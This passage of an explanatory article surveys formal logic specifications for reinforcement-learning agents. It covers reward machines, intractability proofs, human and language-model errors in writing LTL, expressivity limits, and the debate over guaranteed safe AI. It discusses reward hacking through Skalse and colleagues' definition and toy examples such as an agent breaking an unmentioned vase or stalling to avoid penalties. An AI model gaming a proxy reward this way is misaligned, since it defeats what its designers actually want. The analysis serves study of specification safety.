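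An early method gave a fixed reward each time the formula's automaton reached an accepting state. For a formula such as GF charge ("keep returning to the charger for ever"), the agent gets a reward for each visit. As Alur and colleagues recount, Hahn and colleagues showed in 2019 that this method can favour the wrong policy if the discount factor is below 1.

In a constructed example, one robot policy always visits the charger every ten steps. Another has a 0.1 probability of getting stuck and never visiting it, and otherwise visits it at every step. The first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.9. But with a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.99, the first has an expected discounted return of about 10.5 and the second 90, so an agent maximizing this return would prefer the second.

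Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of discounted reward solves the problem in general, even for "eventually reach the goal". Suppose a quick route reaches the goal 99% of the time and a slow one always does. The slow route is more likely to satisfy the formula, but the quick one earns more discounted reward if the slow one takes long enough. For any reward machine and any discount factor below 1, there are transition probabilities for which the wrong policy earns the most reward. The result also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, and it extends to safety formulas. It assumes that the designer fixes the reward without knowing the probabilities and leaves the environment unchanged.

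One response is eventual discounting, which applies the discount only at steps that earn a reward, so waiting does not reduce the return. In the charger example, the reliable policy is now worth 100 and the risky one still 90, so the reward ranks them correctly. But if the alternative to the risky policy is one that visits the charger 500 times and then never again, the reward favors that alternative, which is worth 99.3 even though it is certain to violate the formula. Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects the ranking, because the risky policy is then worth 9,000 and the other about 488. Alur and colleagues describe several schemes of this kind that work once a parameter is close enough to 1. How close depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a designer cannot choose a safe value in advance.

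Another option is to drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. Alur and colleagues show that reward machines can then express "eventually" and "always" requirements correctly. They also prove that no single machine that reads only labels can correctly express GF b, where b is any proposition, in every environment. They leave open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states could do so.

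*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that such reward machines exist for every LTL formula. The machines need memory to handle tasks such as a car having to visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visited long ago and then drove on has the same long-run average reward as one that never visited. A reward machine can distinguish the two because its state records the visit. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns an optimal policy, but only in the limit of infinite training.

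That restriction is unavoidable for most formulas. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of samples only if the formula's truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps, which rules out "eventually reach the goal". The limit on samples may depend on the size of the environment, the accuracy and the confidence, but not on the transition probabilities.

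In their illustration, an agent has two actions. One leads to the goal with a small probability p per attempt, the other leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. Until the agent has seen one of these transitions, it can only guess which action is which. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For 90% confidence, that is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent does not know p, it cannot tell when it has enough samples. Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety formulas.

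These theorems concern what rewards can express and what algorithms can guarantee, and they do not show that trained agents game their rewards. Yang and colleagues also point out ways around their result, such as knowing the smallest transition probability in advance or using formulas with a fixed time limit. Many experiments in small worlds impose a time limit without comment by capping the length of episodes. The time limit then becomes part of the requirement, and an agent may prefer a risky route that finishes in time to a safe one that takes too long.

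## Does writing the objective in logic cure misspecification?

An objective written in logic has one exact meaning, so people can inspect it and programs can test it before training begins. A program can list traces that satisfy the formula, or search a model of the environment for one that satisfies it but breaks another rule the designer has in mind. Well-separation checks find assumptions that a controller could break, and Bacchiani's audit finds clauses that successful runs never needed. Once a designer knows about a gap, a single clause can close it, as G ¬button_pressed did in Safe Interruptibility. In a weighted-sum reward, by contrast, a new term can upset the balance among the old ones.

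Most of this helps only if someone notices the gap, and people turn out to be poor at that.

### Can people spot a missing requirement?

Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors. They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, using signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can refer to measured quantities and time intervals.

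Each participant judged 30 cases from a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each case showed the starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to avoid any red agents, which did not move, and bring the flag home. Participants chose from three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it and still loses. The last answer describes a specification gap.

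On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants judged most of the valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan.

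Participants did not score significantly better when they saw the specification as indented English text or a decision tree instead of the raw formula, so the symbols were not the whole problem. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods did somewhat better than the others, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

All participants were new to this kind of task and had no software to help them. A model checker could have found the losing plans, but only if given a formal definition of winning. In a real task, the designer may have got that definition wrong.

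People find it harder still to write formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying mistakes in LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed an error in the introduction to the logic. They asked students and researchers to translate short statements in both directions:

| Group | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
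|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers with some experience of LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate everyday error, because the questions had produced many mistakes in an earlier round. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". In the office world, that would turn G ¬decoration into ¬decoration, which applies only to the first moment of the episode. The paper also wrongly describes (G red) U ¬red as a formula that no trace can satisfy, when any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies it.

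### Leaving the translation to a language model

Language models can now translate requirements into LTL formulas. *LTLGuard* (2026) tests models small enough that an organisation could run them on its own computers. The method constrains the model's output to legal LTL syntax and shows it relevant examples. With the best settings, a model with 12 billion parameters produced well-formed formulas for 92.8% of requirements and correct ones for 67.1%. About a quarter of its answers were well-formed but wrong, which a syntax check would not catch. A model with 7 billion parameters was correct at most 40.0% of the time, up from 7.1% without the method. Larger models may do much better.

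In addition to syntax, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests whether a formula is satisfiable and whether it is non-trivial. These two tests catch some blunders, but the faulty epoxy rule, ¬G epoxy, would pass both, since some traces satisfy it and others do not. The study mainly measures whether the output is logically equivalent to a reference formula. Benchmarks supply reference formulas, but a designer who already had one for a new requirement would not need the translation.

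Someone therefore still has to compare the formula with the requirement. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses reviewers for this, on 15 requirements from real documents. The language model explains each formula in plain English, and the reviewers judge whether the formula matches the requirement in meaning. This division of labour looks sensible, because people in the study by Greenman and colleagues made about half as many errors reading LTL as writing it. But a reviewer who understands every clause may still miss what the clauses together allow, as the capture-the-flag players did.

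### Can the language say what the designer means?

Some objectives cannot be expressed in a given formalism, even by a designer who makes no mistakes. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives. They count an objective as expressible only if the formalism can rank all policies in the desired order, which is stricter than requiring it to put the right policy at the top.

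LTL fails this test when an objective ranks outcomes at more than two levels. Suppose a designer thinks that a clean delivery is best, a delivery with one broken decoration is second best, and no delivery is worst. If the environment and policies are deterministic, each policy produces a single trace, and any formula is either true or false of that trace. At least two of the three policies that produce these outcomes must therefore tie. A reward machine can separate all three because it can assign a different reward to each outcome.

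Reward machines are limited in a different way, because with discounting they cannot express some objectives that temporal logic can. In a constructed example, a robot stands outside a door, and at every step it goes through with probability p and otherwise waits. The formula F inside ("eventually inside") holds with probability 1 for any positive p and with probability 0 if p is zero. It therefore ranks all positive values of p equally and above p = 0. A reward machine with discounting cannot reproduce this ranking because its expected reward is continuous in p. If the expected reward were the same for every positive p, it would also be the same at p = 0.

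This second limit does little harm here, because a machine that rewards entering makes p = 1 the best policy, and that policy also satisfies the formula. The limit on LTL matters more in practice, because designers often care how badly an agent fails. They can assign weights to several formulas, but choosing the weights is the kind of tuning that many of them turned to logic to avoid.

### Obligations that apply after a violation

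Laws and ethical rules often include contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once someone has broken another rule. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, writes that LTL is ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less well suited to norms like these.

The office world can show why. Suppose the agent must not break decorations, but must sweep up if it does break one. The obvious formula is

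G ¬decoration ∧ G(decoration → F sweep)

The second clause adds nothing, because it holds vacuously if no decoration ever breaks, and if one does break, the whole formula is false whether or not the agent sweeps. An agent that has broken a decoration therefore gains nothing by cleaning up. Deleting the first clause would let the agent break any number of decorations, provided it sweeps afterwards. The designer wants three grades (nothing broken, broken and swept, broken and left), but a single formula can distinguish only two.

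A designer can get the three grades by attaching separate penalties to the two rules, as the normative restraining bolt does. A richer logic does not automatically remove the problem. Neufeld's method uses defeasible deontic logic, which has explicit symbols for obligation and permission, and penalises the agent for any action that a theorem prover finds forbidden. Suppose an agent can take only one of the actions a, b and c, and ought to do a or, failing that, b. The duty to do a makes both b and c forbidden, so the agent receives the same penalty for either, even though b is better than c. Neufeld suggests grading the penalties by how much of the rule system an action violates.

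### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A requirement that the designer never considered is a harder problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to leave something out of a reward. They call the reward the agent receives the proxy and the one the designer cares about the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order.

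Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the other two. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, this kind of reversal cannot happen, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not.

The problem returns when policies can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another always cleans only the attic. The second policy scores higher on the two-room proxy (1 versus 0.5) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 1.5).

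Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any finite environment where all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and slight changes to a random policy can shift these frequencies in many directions. Unless one of the two conditions holds, some shift raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

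The theorem covers Markov rewards, so it also applies to a formula compiled into a discounted reward machine, provided the true objective is also a reward over the same pairs of environment state and machine state. The theorem does not directly cover the probability of satisfying a formula, but leaving out a clause can cause the same kind of reversal there. Suppose the designer asks for coffee but forgets to include a clause protecting a vase. One route always gets the coffee but breaks the vase, while another avoids the vase and gets the coffee 90% of the time. The first route scores higher under the written formula (1 against 0.9) but lower under the complete one (0 against 0.9).

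If every outcome is certain, leaving out a clause cannot reverse the ranking of two policies, because any run that satisfies the complete formula also satisfies the shorter one. This is a small advantage for logic, but both routes can still satisfy the shorter formula, and then the agent has no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking. Training may never reach the policies that expose the difference between the proxy and the true reward.

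### Counting the effect on others by default

One response is to give the agent a general reason to avoid harm, so that the designer does not have to list every way of causing it. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, who include three of the inventors of reward machines, add a term for how well others can do after the agent has finished. When the agent reaches a final state s′, it receives

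α₁ · (its own reward) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function for another person or agent, giving the return they could expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others.

They tested a version of this idea in a grid world where two agents each have to make a box in a factory. The factory has only one key. When both agents worked at the same time, the results depended on α₂, with α₁ fixed at 1:

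| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent go first |

Nobody wrote a rule about returning the key. The first agent loses 1 point by returning it and saves the second agent 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points a weight even slightly above 1/90.

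This basic term rewards help as well as penalising harm. In another example, agents take turns playing with a doll, and the considerate agent leaves it closer to most of the others. A variant replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. With this variant, the agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of the others worse off. Another variant protects other agents' ability to use their skills.

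The method replaces a list of forbidden effects with a list of those who might be affected and what they value, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address how to obtain a realistic version of the new list. If nobody on it values the vase, the agent has no reason to avoid breaking it. The extra term can also reward stalling, as the restraining bolt did, because an agent that never finishes is never penalized for the damage it has done. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent can finish from every state.

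### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply formal specification far beyond grid worlds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that an AI system meets the specification within the model.

Dickson argues in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For instance, engineers verified the onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars but had no proof that the rover would land safely.

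Dickson's strongest argument is that "harm" is hard to define. A proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce anything harmful requires a complete definition of harmful DNA. A sequence might be dangerous as the genome of a virus or when inserted into a human cell. Dickson argues that to predict precisely what a new virus does, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Misinformation is even harder to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context.

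According to a comment on the essay, the proposals are narrower than this. A synthesiser could come with a proof that it cannot make certain known pathogens, and a computer with a proof that nobody can log in without the right credentials. Neither proof requires a theory of harm or a simulated body. Proponents add that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could safely use a design from an AI system they do not trust if the design came with a valid proof of the right property.

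The narrower specification is much easier to write, but a synthesiser that provably blocks every pathogen on a list may still make a dangerous sequence that is not on it. Proponents can answer that blocking known pathogens is very valuable in itself, and that engineers can extend the list.

The two sides also differ over how strong a guarantee has to be. Dickson takes the proponents to be promising a failure rate of zero. Max Tegmark asks for less in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds and compares this to the rules for selling medicines. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but says many papers "substantially over-claim".

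Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would soon help with modelling and specification. AI systems have since become far better at proving theorems, so the effort verification requires is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. They have made less progress on specification, and the translation studies of 2026 start from requirements that people have already written down. An AI system could also propose requirements that its users had overlooked, but someone would then have to judge whether the longer list was complete.
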